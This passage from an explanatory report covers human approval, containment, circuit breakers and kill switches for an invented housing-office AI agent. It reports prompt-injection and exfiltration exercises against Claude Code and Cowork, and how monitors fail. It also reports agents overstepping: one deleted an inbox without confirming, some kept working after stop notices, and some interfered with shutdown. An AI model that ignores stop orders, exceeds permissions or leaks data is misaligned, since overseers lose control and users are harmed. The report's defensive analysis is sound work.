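The best recent figures on approval come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of these prompts, and later gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

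A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

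The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are at work. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A housing clerk is professionally responsible for the tenant's money and usually has more than one line of text to go on. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing a new default that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. The decline over a session is more likely than the 13.6% figure to carry over to a housing office, because a clerk can also see hundreds of similar requests in a day, nearly all of them fine to approve.

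People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. They can do this because they are experts watching their own work. On a portal, the tenant can't see what the RPA bot is doing, and no clerk follows the conversation.

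Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89.0%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%. An earlier version of the check did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

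A housing office could use such a check to refuse or flag calls before a clerk sees them, but the check could not replace the clerk where the law requires meaningful human involvement, however well the software scores.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose the housing portal receives 6,000 requests a day and the office wants a clerk to approve each one. At 90 seconds per request, that takes 150 staff hours a day. The office would need 20 clerks if each reviewed for 7.5 hours without a break, or 30 if each could manage only five hours of careful reviewing a day.

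A manager with three reviewers may expect them to work faster. At ten seconds each, the 6,000 requests take under 17 hours. In ten seconds a clerk can read a name and an account number, but can't open the evidence or phone anyone.

| What the clerks review | Requests a day | Time for each | Staff hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with a basic check | 6,000 | 90 seconds | 150 | 20 |
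| Everything, at a glance | 6,000 | 10 seconds | 16.7 | 3 |
| Tier 3 only, with a proper check | 240 | 5 minutes | 20 | 3 |

The last row assumes that 4% of requests are in Tier 3. With the same three reviewers, the office could then give each request five minutes instead of ten seconds. This leaves little spare capacity, because three people can handle 270 requests a day, but when one is ill the other two can handle only 180 and the backlog grows by 60 a day. Reviewers will be tempted to catch up by checking less. It is safer for the office to let the waiting time grow, show it to tenants, and bring in trained staff from other teams once it passes a set limit. The Government of Canada expects a plan for an agent to state how much oversight the agent needs, how the department will resource that oversight and how the department will deal with reviewers' fatigue.

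### A screen for changing bank details

When the woman on Mill Lane switches banks, the clerk who gets her request could see a box with the words "The assistant recommends updating payment details. Approve?" The clerk would have nothing to check. A better screen, also invented, might contain the following.

| Part of the screen | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Exact effect | £620 a month will go to the account ending 4471 instead of the one ending 0932, starting with Friday's payment |
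| Source | The tenant typed the number in the portal chat at 10:42 today, and the session included no uploads |
| Evidence | Her bank statement, which she sent separately, opens beside the request |
| What is unusual | She reset her password yesterday, and the same account number appears on another tenant's case |
| If nobody acts | Payments continue to the old account |
| Choices | Refuse, ask the tenant, or approve |

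The office's own software should fill in the approval screen from the records and the login history. If the agent wrote the text, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could make it describe a fraudulent change as routine. Anthropic designed its automated check on the same principle. The check receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

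The screen should show unusual facts only when there are some. If it warned the clerk about every password reset in the past year, she would soon stop reading the warnings. In this case the repeated account number matters most. It might belong to a couple with separate claims, or to a fraudster collecting several people's rent. The clerk could check by calling a phone number recorded before the password reset.

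Refusing should take one click, with an optional reason. Many systems instead make the clerk fill in a form to refuse but not to approve, which steers a busy person towards approving. Approving should take more effort. For example, the clerk could type the last four digits of the new account number from the bank statement, which she can't do without opening it. The screen should have no "approve all" button, and each approval should cover only the change shown.

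When refusal is easy, a clerk who worries about blame may refuse anything slightly odd, and a tenant who has closed her old account could then miss a rent payment. The office should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, and it should make "ask the tenant" as quick to choose as "refuse".

### Testing the reviewers

The office can't tell from an approval rate whether its clerks would notice a bad request, and real fraud may be too rare to show it. It can find out by mixing seeded cases into the normal queue. These are invented requests with a known fault, such as a bank statement in a different name or an account number that differs from the evidence by a digit. Staff should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. The RPA wrapper must reject these cases even if a clerk approves them, so that they do no harm.

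Suppose the clerks catch 30 of 40 seeded cases. The catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 60% to 86%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a working check from one that catches almost nothing. If the rate falls late in the day, the office can shorten shifts or send fewer requests to the queue. If managers use the results to punish individuals, clerks will probably start refusing everything, so some seeded cases should be requests that deserve approval.

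Seeding may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage partly for this reason. If a housing office sees one fraudulent bank change a week among 1,200 requests, five seeded cases a day would raise the share of bad requests from under 0.1% to about 2%. Searching images is different from reading case files, so the size of any benefit is uncertain.

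Clerks also lose skills that they no longer use. The Government of Canada recommends that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. In the housing office, a clerk could process 20 address changes a month from the original requests without seeing the agent's proposals. A difference might mean that the agent made an error or that the clerk needs retraining.

Separation of duties means that no single person can both start and complete a risky action. Without it, a dishonest clerk could ask the agent to prepare a change of bank details and then approve the change herself, and the log would show an ordinary request and approval. The software should send the request to someone else for approval, and neither the agent nor the clerk should be able to choose who. The team that built the agent should not approve its actions either, because the team has an interest in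 keeping queues short.

Requiring two approvals for everything helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of bad requests independently, together they would catch about 25%. Their checks are rarely independent, because they look at the same screen and each may relax knowing the other is checking too. A second approver is more useful if they check something different, such as phoning the tenant while the first clerk examines the bank statement.

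### Fewer approvals, or more?

The case for fewer approvals is that attention is limited, so a clerk who reviews 80 risky requests will catch more than one who glances at 2,000 mixed ones. This holds only if the tiers send enough of the harmful requests to the clerk. Let s be the share of harmful requests that reach the queue, c the share of those that a careful clerk catches, and h the share that a hurried clerk would catch if every request went to the queue. Fewer approvals catch more harmful requests when

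s × c > h

Suppose a hurried clerk reviews every request and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose also that a careful clerk reviews only the queue and catches 60% of the harmful requests in it, which is a guess. The careful clerk catches at least as many as the hurried one if the tiers send at least 23% of the harmful requests to the queue. If they send 70%, the careful clerk catches 42% of all the harmful requests, about three times as many as the hurried one. The office can estimate the clerk's catch rate (c) from seeded cases, but the share of harmful requests sent to the queue (s) is harder to measure because nobody examines the requests that skip it.

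Opponents of cutting approvals can point to those requests. The tiers are based on dangers that somebody foresaw, so an unforeseen error may never reach a clerk. The 200 early address changes were all ordinary Tier 2 actions before the office had a rule about many changes from one building, so s was zero for that mistake. At ten seconds each, a clerk could have checked all 200 in just over half an hour, and even such a poor check would probably have revealed the pattern.

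The office can recover some of this protection by sampling completed actions. Spot checks are reasonable for address changes and confirmations, but they don't provide the human involvement that the ICO requires for significant decisions. Suppose a clerk checks a random 100 of the day's 5,760 automatic actions and recognises every error she sees. If a new fault affects one action in 50, she has an 87% chance of finding it on the first day. If it affects one in 1,000, her chance is under 10% a day, and the fault will run for about ten days on average and affect about 60 people before she finds it.

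## How is damage limited before anyone notices a fault?

A clerk who samples 100 of the housing assistant's actions a day may need ten days to find a rare fault, and nobody samples on Sunday nights. Containment means limits that work while nobody is watching, whether or not the agent cooperates. These limits reduce the blast radius, the number of people, records and systems that one fault can affect before somebody stops it.

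Better models still need such limits. In one test cited in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on the older model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. A portal with thousands of users has to plan for the higher rate.

### An estimate for email

Suppose a software update makes the portal replay months of old address changes. The housing assistant treats each one as a new request and emails the tenant to confirm the change. Tenants who haven't changed anything recently will suspect fraud. The assistant sends 40 messages a minute, and the office takes 20 minutes to notice, 10 to decide something is wrong and 5 to stop it.

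harmful actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) − actions still held back

Without limits, an assistant that sends 40 emails a minute would send 1,400 in the 35 minutes before the office stops it. If the mail server accepts only 50 messages an hour from the assistant and queues each one for 15 minutes before sending it, the server accepts about 29 messages in that time. About 17 of them are sent, and the last 12 or so are still in the queue when the office stops the assistant. Those 12 stay unsent only if the stop also freezes the queue.

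| Protection | Emails written in 35 minutes | Emails that leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 15-minute delay only | 1,400 | 800 |
| 50 an hour only | 29 | 29 |
| Both | 29 | 17 |

These figures assume a steady rate, which an hourly limit doesn't guarantee. At 40 a minute, the assistant would use up its 50 messages in 75 seconds, and all 50 would have left the queue before the stop. If the count restarted on the hour, the assistant could send 50 at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00. Counting messages over the past 60 minutes would prevent the second batch, but not the initial burst. Spacing messages at least 72 seconds apart would prevent both, but tenants who sign in at the same moment would then get their confirmations one at a time.

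The estimate also assumes that the 35 minutes is fixed, which may not be true. If the office learns of faults only from complaints, and one recipient in 100 phones, the first call comes after about 100 emails on average, whatever the sending rate. Sending 100 emails takes two and a half minutes at 40 a minute and two hours at 50 an hour. The 15-minute delay also postpones every call by 15 minutes. The limit still helps after the first call, because only 12 or 13 more messages join the queue while staff decide and act, compared with 600 without it. But both the limit and the delay work much better if software checks the queue.

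### One agent to read and another to act

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend dividing the work among agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and strictly controlling what passes between them. In the housing office, one agent could read uploaded documents in an environment with no case tools and no network connection. It would return three fixed fields: the document type, the new address and the date it takes effect. A second agent would have the case tools but would not see the documents.

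IMDA also prefers that agents pass each other structured fields rather than free text, because structured fields carry fewer unintended instructions. A hidden paragraph asking for the details of every tenant in the street wouldn't fit into any of the three fields, but a false address would. Anthropic warns that a system may trust a second agent's report more than the raw document because the report seems to come from inside the system, and an attacker can exploit this. An address from an upload should therefore stay in Tier 3 even after the reading agent has extracted it.

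The date field might have prevented the 200 early address changes. If the reading agent had copied the date correctly, ordinary software could have held a change dated 1 December until that day. The drawback is that tenants with unusual letters have to wait for a clerk. For example, a hospital's note that someone will be away for "six weeks or so" has no exact date to enter.

Stability Solutions, a company described in IMDA's framework, separates its agents by audience. Its 26 internal agents can access as much company information as possible. Its first public agent has a separate memory that holds only selected data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. But the internal agents select that data, so the separation depends partly on a model's judgement. A housing portal with 6,000 requests a day also couldn't vet messages by hand.

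An injected instruction that gets into an agent's lasting memory is loaded again every time the agent starts. The office can also prevent this by giving each conversation a fresh environment and deleting it afterwards, but a tenant who comes back the next day may then have to explain her situation again.

### Restricted network exits

The strictest useful network rule is to block every outgoing connection except those on a short list. Anthropic learned the value of this rule in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included reading a file of passwords and keys and sending it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter looking for text that contradicted the user's wishes could not have caught this, because the employee had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only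 limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

Even a short list of allowed destinations can let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to those servers with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The check on outgoing requests had covered only the destination. It now also rejects any request that doesn't carry the machine's own session key. The housing office would have the same weakness if it allowed connections to a cloud storage company where anyone can open an account.

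Restricting an agent to a list of approved web addresses can break services for users. If the postcode lookup service moves to a new address, for example, address changes fail until somebody updates the list. Isolation can also prevent security staff from monitoring the agent. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic's remedy of exporting logs afterwards doesn't provide live monitoring. In an early version, any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside the machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs.

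However, restricting what an agent can do can also mean fewer approval requests for staff. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%. A housing office might let the reading agent open any upload without approval, because it cannot send anything out.

### Checking the walls from outside

Incidents in 2026 showed that some AI test environments believed to be isolated were not. The team that builds an environment tests only the ways out it has thought of, so somebody else has to verify the isolation from outside.

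The housing office could set up a computer on the public internet and ask a tester who didn't build the system to try to reach that computer from inside the agent's environment, by web, email or any other route. The tester then checks what arrived at the outside computer, because the environment's own logs may omit the route that was open. The tester should spend most time on parts the office wrote itself, because at Anthropic the custom-built exit filter failed while the widely used isolation software held. A clean result covers only the routes tried and the version tested, so the office has to repeat the test after every major update.

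Limits on data access need a similar test. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy featured in IMDA's framework, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited by logging in under seven accounts with different access rights. Knovel asked increasingly indirect questions about areas each account wasn't entitled to see, then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. It also gave the agent partly correct internal instructions to see whether it would complete them. A housing office could run the same tests with invented tenants.

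### Limits per case and per hour

A limit per case stops an agent that is stuck in a loop or controlled by a thief. The housing assistant might be allowed at most one address change and three emails per case per day. An hourly limit across all cases stops faults that spread from case to case, like the replayed address changes.

A lower hourly limit holds back more faulty messages but also delays more correct ones. An office that sends 400 confirmations in an eight-hour day averages 50 an hour, so a limit of 50 would delay correct messages every busy morning. A limit of 100 would avoid most of those delays but let through about twice as many faulty messages. In its *Agentic AI addendum*, the Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to provide a fallback for when a tool reaches its rate limit. In the housing office, the portal could tell the tenant that her change is saved and her email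 will follow.

The hourly limit of 50 messages has to apply to the agent as a whole. If the portal runs ten copies of the assistant at busy times and each has its own limit, the real limit is 500. A troublemaker could try to block everyone else by using up the shared limit, but the limit per case prevents this. A daily limit is also needed, because a patient attacker could stay within 50 messages an hour and still send 1,200 a day.

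### Delayed messages and staged changes

The case for delayed sending comes from human mistakes. *Sending bulk emails*, the law firm Blake Morgan's summary of guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists a delay before release as an example of a security measure, because it leaves time to correct errors. According to SCL's *ICO publishes new guidance on sending bulk communication by email*, organisations had reported nearly a thousand breaches since 2019 in which someone failed to use the BCC field properly, which let recipients see one another's addresses. Local government was among the five worst sectors. An agent whose email tool sends one message per case can't make that mistake, but it can still send the wrong message to hundreds of people.

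The delay leaves a tenant uncertain for 15 minutes, which is tolerable for a confirmation. A login code that expires after ten minutes would be useless by then, so the portal should send login codes through a separate system that the agent can't use.

Database changes can also be staged. The agent writes a tenant's new address, for example, to a waiting list. Ordinary software later checks the list for patterns such as 40 changes in one building and copies the address to the live record, perhaps that night. This suits the old case system because the RPA bot can work through the list when no clerk is using the screens. Until the address is copied, the tenant has two addresses on file, so clerks must be able to see both, and letters may still go to the old one.

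Version history records each field's previous value, when it changed and which agent action changed it, so that staff can reverse a faulty batch. The software should restore an address only if the current one is still what the agent entered, and list the rest for a clerk. If 30 of the 200 tenants have already corrected their addresses by hand, restoring everything to its state on Friday could undo their corrections.

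### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses the agent or narrows its permissions when something crosses a limit. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means working and "open" means cut off. *Circuit Breakers for AI Agents That Touch Real Systems*, a blog post by the engineer negiadventures, describes the usual software version. After several failures in a short period, the breaker opens and blocks further calls. It then goes "half-open" to let a trial call through, and closes if that call succeeds. In the post's sample log, the cycle takes 52 seconds.

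A breaker can close automatically after a service crashes, because a successful trial call shows that the service works again. If it opened for a security reason, such as a suspected attack, it should stay open until a person closes it, because an attacker can wait out the 52 seconds.

If the old case system saves a change but the connection drops before it confirms this, the agent may assume the change failed and try again. The blog post recommends idempotency keys, unique numbers that let the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Without them, a tenant could get the same email five times before the breaker opened.

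The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for "trigger-action protocols", rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also recommend graceful degradation, in which the agent keeps some functions when others fail. IMDA would match the response to the alert, from a review at a scheduled time to a temporary halt and, for a catastrophe, termination with a fallback service. For the invented housing assistant, the steps could be:

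1. Actions like the suspicious one, such as changes from the same building, go to a clerk.
2. The assistant can read the signed-in person's record and write drafts, but can't change or send anything.
3. The assistant can only search public guidance.
4. The office shuts the assistant down completely.

The first step has to be limited to a small share of cases, because the office's three reviewers can handle 270 requests a day and already receive 240. If a breaker sent all 5,760 of the day's automatic actions to them, the backlog would grow by 5,730 a day. When a fault affects many kinds of case, it is better to go straight to the second step and offer tenants an ordinary online form.

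The triggers below are usable because ordinary software can count them. The thresholds are invented, and an office would set its own after observing a few weeks of normal traffic.

| Trigger | Possible fault | Harmless explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate refuses three calls in one session | Hidden text, or a user probing for weaknesses | The model has misunderstood a tool | Step 2 for that session |
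| One record opened outside the case | The database limits have failed | Almost none | Step 3 for everyone |
| 20 identical messages in ten minutes | A replay or a bulk error | A busy morning, since confirmations share one template | Freeze the email queue |
| Two screen errors in a row from the RPA bot | An update has changed the old system's screens | A slow network | Pause that bot routine |

Access to a single record outside the case is enough to stop a run, because the database should make such access impossible. Refused requests need a higher threshold, since an agent may be refused once and then find a permitted way to finish the task. As an example of a threshold in use, IMDA reports that Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, has software that ends a run if the agent's answer fails quality checks three times.

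### False alarms

Some triggers need judgement, such as whether an action goes beyond what the tenant asked for. An office could use a second model for that, as Anthropic does for Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that one version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of overeager actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* says the 0.4% is based on 10,000 real requests. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

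Suppose a check with the same error rates examines the portal's 6,000 daily requests, and six of them would lead to a harmful action.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless | 24 | 5,970 | 5,994 |

Only five of the 29 alarms are genuine, about one in six, although the check raises no alarm for 99.6% of harmless requests. Harmless requests are so common that even this small error rate produces more false alarms than genuine ones. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the office would see about one genuine alarm every two days, along with 48 false ones.

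If every alarm paused the whole assistant for 15 minutes, 29 alarms a day would stop the service for more than seven hours. If each alarm held only the action that triggered it, 24 tenants would wait for a clerk without good reason, and everyone else would notice nothing. The office can reserve the full pause for cases where three alarms occur within ten minutes. The 24 false alarms alone would trigger it about once every three days, assuming they are independent and spread evenly over the day.

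The rule of three alarms would miss a fault that affects one household at a time, so the single action must still wait. The rule could also miss a large fault, because a check that misses one misread letter may miss 200 copies of it. The counted triggers don't depend on a model's reading of the letter, so the office needs them as well as the alarms. It also has to measure its own error rates, since the rates given here come from software development.

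### The control tower

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires agencies to monitor each agent continuously. This may include tracking failed tool calls, actions outside the agent's permitted scope and unusual use of computing power. The DTA also recommends, but does not require, a "control tower", a central layer where managers and technical staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose. The control tower may also recommend or automate responses to incidents.

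For an office with one agent, a control tower could be a single page of counts, such as the day's address changes grouped by building. That page would have shown the 200 early changes within an hour or two to anyone working that weekend. A circuit breaker could use the same count when nobody is working.

Under the Australian list, the control tower may ensure that each agent uses the best available model for its performance and cost. A person should approve any switch to another model, because the office would have to repeat its trials. Automatic responses should only be able to take permissions away, so that an attacker who gets into the control tower can interrupt the service but can't give the agent new powers.

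Monitoring also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the assistant reports saving 60 addresses but the case system shows 75 changes, staff should find out where the other 15 came from. Missing data should count as a warning too. IMDA advises denying an action when the system for approving it fails, and the office can apply the same rule to monitoring. If monitoring data stop arriving, the assistant should lose its power to change records or send email until the data return.

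## What must a kill switch do to stop an agent?

Automatic limits respond to faults that software can count. When a clerk notices a fault that these limits don't cover, someone has to stop the housing assistant by hand. A kill switch has to act on the software around the model, because the model may ignore a plain-language instruction to stop.

### Asking and enforcing

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw email agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox without asking. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. It stopped only when she ended every process on that machine, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. These reports rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

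*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents obey such a request. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory and workload, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice to stop and report back, either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working in all 40 trials and ran about 2.5 further commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output, and although they always mentioned it when it was in the conversation, they still finished the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the notice in the output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

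In another experiment, Munirathinam tested six models on a simulated task and added an interceptor, a program outside the model that scans each tool result and ends the run when it finds the notice. The interceptor stopped all 120 runs with the notice and none of the 60 without it. When the same models were left to decide whether to stop, they stopped in only 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 runs.

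The interceptor scored perfectly by design, because it ends the run before the model gets another turn. The other rates are less certain. The study is small, has a single author and tested mostly older models, and Gemini's true rate in the first test could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The tasks were short and harmless, so some agents may have been finishing when they ran their last commands. But an office can't rely on a request that some models obey and others ignore, particularly if its supplier may replace the model. In other researchers' tests, some models interfered with a shutdown that would have left their task unfinished.

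The interceptor reacts to text in tool results, so anyone could stop the housing assistant by uploading to the public portal a page that contains the notice. The office's stop signal should instead be a setting in the policy gate that only authorised staff and monitoring software can turn on.

### What is still running after the model stops

Stopping the model leaves other software running. Confirmations may still be waiting in the mail queue, an RPA bot may be halfway through a case, and a scheduled task may be due to copy the day's new addresses into the live records that night. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

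The housing office could use this order for an ordinary fault:

| Order | What is still active | What it could do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool calls from every copy of the assistant | Start new actions | Set the gate to refuse all of them |
| 2 | Unsent mail | Reach tenants and landlords | Freeze the queue at the mail server |
| 3 | Jobs waiting for the RPA bot | Change more records | Stop giving the bot jobs from the assistant |
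| 4 | The bot's open session | Leave a case half changed | Let it reach a safe point, then log it out |
| 5 | Scheduled tasks and held approvals | Change records hours later | Suspend both |
| 6 | Valid tokens | Let another program act as the assistant | Revoke them and refuse renewals |
| 7 | The model's processes and any sub-agents | Keep working or try another route | Shut them down and block their network links |

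The gate comes first because it stops new work from joining the queues. The mail queue is next because nobody can recall an email. Software can start all seven steps within seconds, but the bot needs its session a little longer to leave the current case in order. If staff suspect an intruder, they should revoke the tokens and cut the network links first, because the intruder may be bypassing the gate. They may then have to repair a half-changed case, but that is usually better than leaving an intruder connected.

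Actions waiting for approval are easy to miss when an agent is stopped. If the assistant is switched off at 10:42 and a clerk approves a pending bank change at 11:30, the credential service will still issue a new key and the bot will make the change. The approval screen therefore has to check the stop setting too.

Sub-agents are smaller agents that do part of the main agent's work, such as the one that reads uploads. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military supply system in which an operator suspends the authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a sub-agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. To prevent this, every delegated job should carry its parent task's number, so that cancelling the task also cancels every job delegated from it.

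Ending a process may not be enough either. Many hosting platforms automatically restart a program that crashes, and a deliberate stop can look like a crash. The platform might start a new copy of the assistant within seconds, so staff have to set the number of permitted copies to zero. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that emergency controls may also need to cut the links between an agent and the computers running its model.

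The kill switch should also preserve evidence, so it has to pause the portal's normal deletion of each conversation's working environment. The Australian Government requires agencies that retire an agent to shut down its processes and deal with its memory, tools, logs and other resources. An office that lists these before launch already has most of the list it needs for the switch.

### Four levels

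Shutting down everything is often unnecessary. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and finding out who controls it. The Australian Government requires agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and map the switches to operational controls. For the invented housing assistant, that could mean four levels:

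| Level | What stops | Example of a suitable fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause one tool | One action, such as template confirmations | The template contains a wrong phone number |
| 2. Make the agent read-only | All changes and outgoing messages | The assistant is entering wrong addresses |
| 3. Stop one agent | The housing assistant, its sub-agents and its queued work | The assistant shows a tenant somebody else's record |
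| 4. Stop all agents | Every agent the authority runs | A supplier's update causes faults in several services |

Level 2 is a poor response to a data leak because a read-only assistant can still look up a record and show it to the wrong person in the chat. A suspected disclosure therefore calls for Level 3 straight away.

Staff who don't know the cause should choose the higher level and lower it once they know more. If the portal's 6,000 daily requests arrive evenly, an unnecessary 15-minute stop at Level 3 affects about 60 people, who can use a form or come back later. Choosing too low a level lets the fault continue while staff believe they have dealt with it.

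### Why a token can outlive a disabled account

Disabling the assistant's account doesn't always end its access immediately. Many login services issue a signed token, a digital key like the gate's short-lived credential but often valid for longer. The receiving system checks the token without contacting the login service, so it can still accept the token after staff have disabled the account.

Suppose the office's cloud email provider accepts 60-minute tokens of this kind, and the assistant gets one at 10:00. If staff disable its account at 10:05, any program holding the token can still send email until 11:00. At 50 evenly spaced messages an hour, that allows about 45 more. The policy gate would refuse new calls from the assistant itself, but it can't stop a thief with a copied token or a forgotten program that connects to the provider directly.

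Short token expiry reduces the delay before a revocation takes effect. With live revocation checks, the receiving system checks with the login service that a token is still valid before acting on it.

| Method | Longest access after the account is disabled | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Token lasting 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Token lasting 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Live check, with the answer reused for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |

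The averages apply if the stop comes at a random moment in a token's life or between two checks, and if the login service refuses to renew the token. Many services also issue a longer-lasting refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. If staff don't revoke the refresh token too, the assistant may get a new five-minute access token every five minutes.

Live checks make every action depend on the login service. If that service crashes, the receiving system has to either refuse every action or accept tokens it can't check. The housing office could require a live check for changes and emails, and refuse them if the login service doesn't respond. For reading records, it could rely on five-minute tokens.

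The old case system checks the service account's password only at login, so if the RPA bot logged in at 8:00, changing the password at 10:42 doesn't affect its open session. The kill switch has to end that session in the case system itself.

### A bot caught between two screens

Suppose an update to the old case system splits a change of bank details across two screens. Saving the first removes the old account, and saving the second adds the new one. A clerk presses the kill switch just after the bot has saved the first screen for the woman on Mill Lane. If the switch stops the bot immediately, her case is left with no bank account, and her £620 can't be paid on Friday.

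Designers of industrial machines face a similar problem, because cutting the power to a moving part may leave it in a dangerous position. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, each with a rough equivalent for the bot.

| Category | On a machine | For the RPA bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | End the bot and its session at once |
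| 1 | Stop under control, then remove power | Finish or undo the current case, then end the session |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Pause the bot but keep it logged in |

An emergency stop on a machine must be Category 0 or 1. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the power on, so the machine can start moving again. Similarly, a bot that is still logged in can resume its work.

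For most faults, the housing office should use a controlled stop with a time limit. The wrapper around the bot takes no new cases. If the bot hasn't saved the first screen, it leaves the record alone. If it has, it puts the old account back, checks that the record has saved correctly and logs out. After 30 seconds the switch ends the session anyway and puts the case on a list for a clerk.

Undoing the change is usually safer than completing it, because the fault that made staff press the switch may also have produced the new account number. But the woman may have closed her old account, so a clerk still has to check with her before Friday. Stopping the bot immediately is better if an intruder may control it, or if the screens have changed so much that trying to undo the change could cause more damage.

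The wrapper should record the old values before the first save, somewhere the bot can't alter them. Even after an immediate stop, staff then have a record of what was half finished, which they need for the repairs set out in the incident playbook.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from December 2027, likewise requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". For a housing portal, a safe state means that no action is half finished and people can still get help by other means, so a stop that removed the woman's bank account without telling anyone would be unlikely to qualify.

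### Knight Capital

Damage can grow quickly when staff look for the cause of a fault before stopping it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US share-trading company, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where customer orders set off old, faulty code. While processing 212 orders, the system made about four million trades.

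The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Knight had no adequate procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. Staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old code too. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

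The SEC's 2010 market-access rule already covered this kind of failure. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have checks that block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set financial limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

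Knight's system did not use a language model, and the rule is mainly about blocking bad orders in advance. Still, a housing authority could copy two parts of the rule. It could control the kill switch itself instead of leaving it to a supplier, and it could have a senior official certify each year that the switch works.

### Who may press it?

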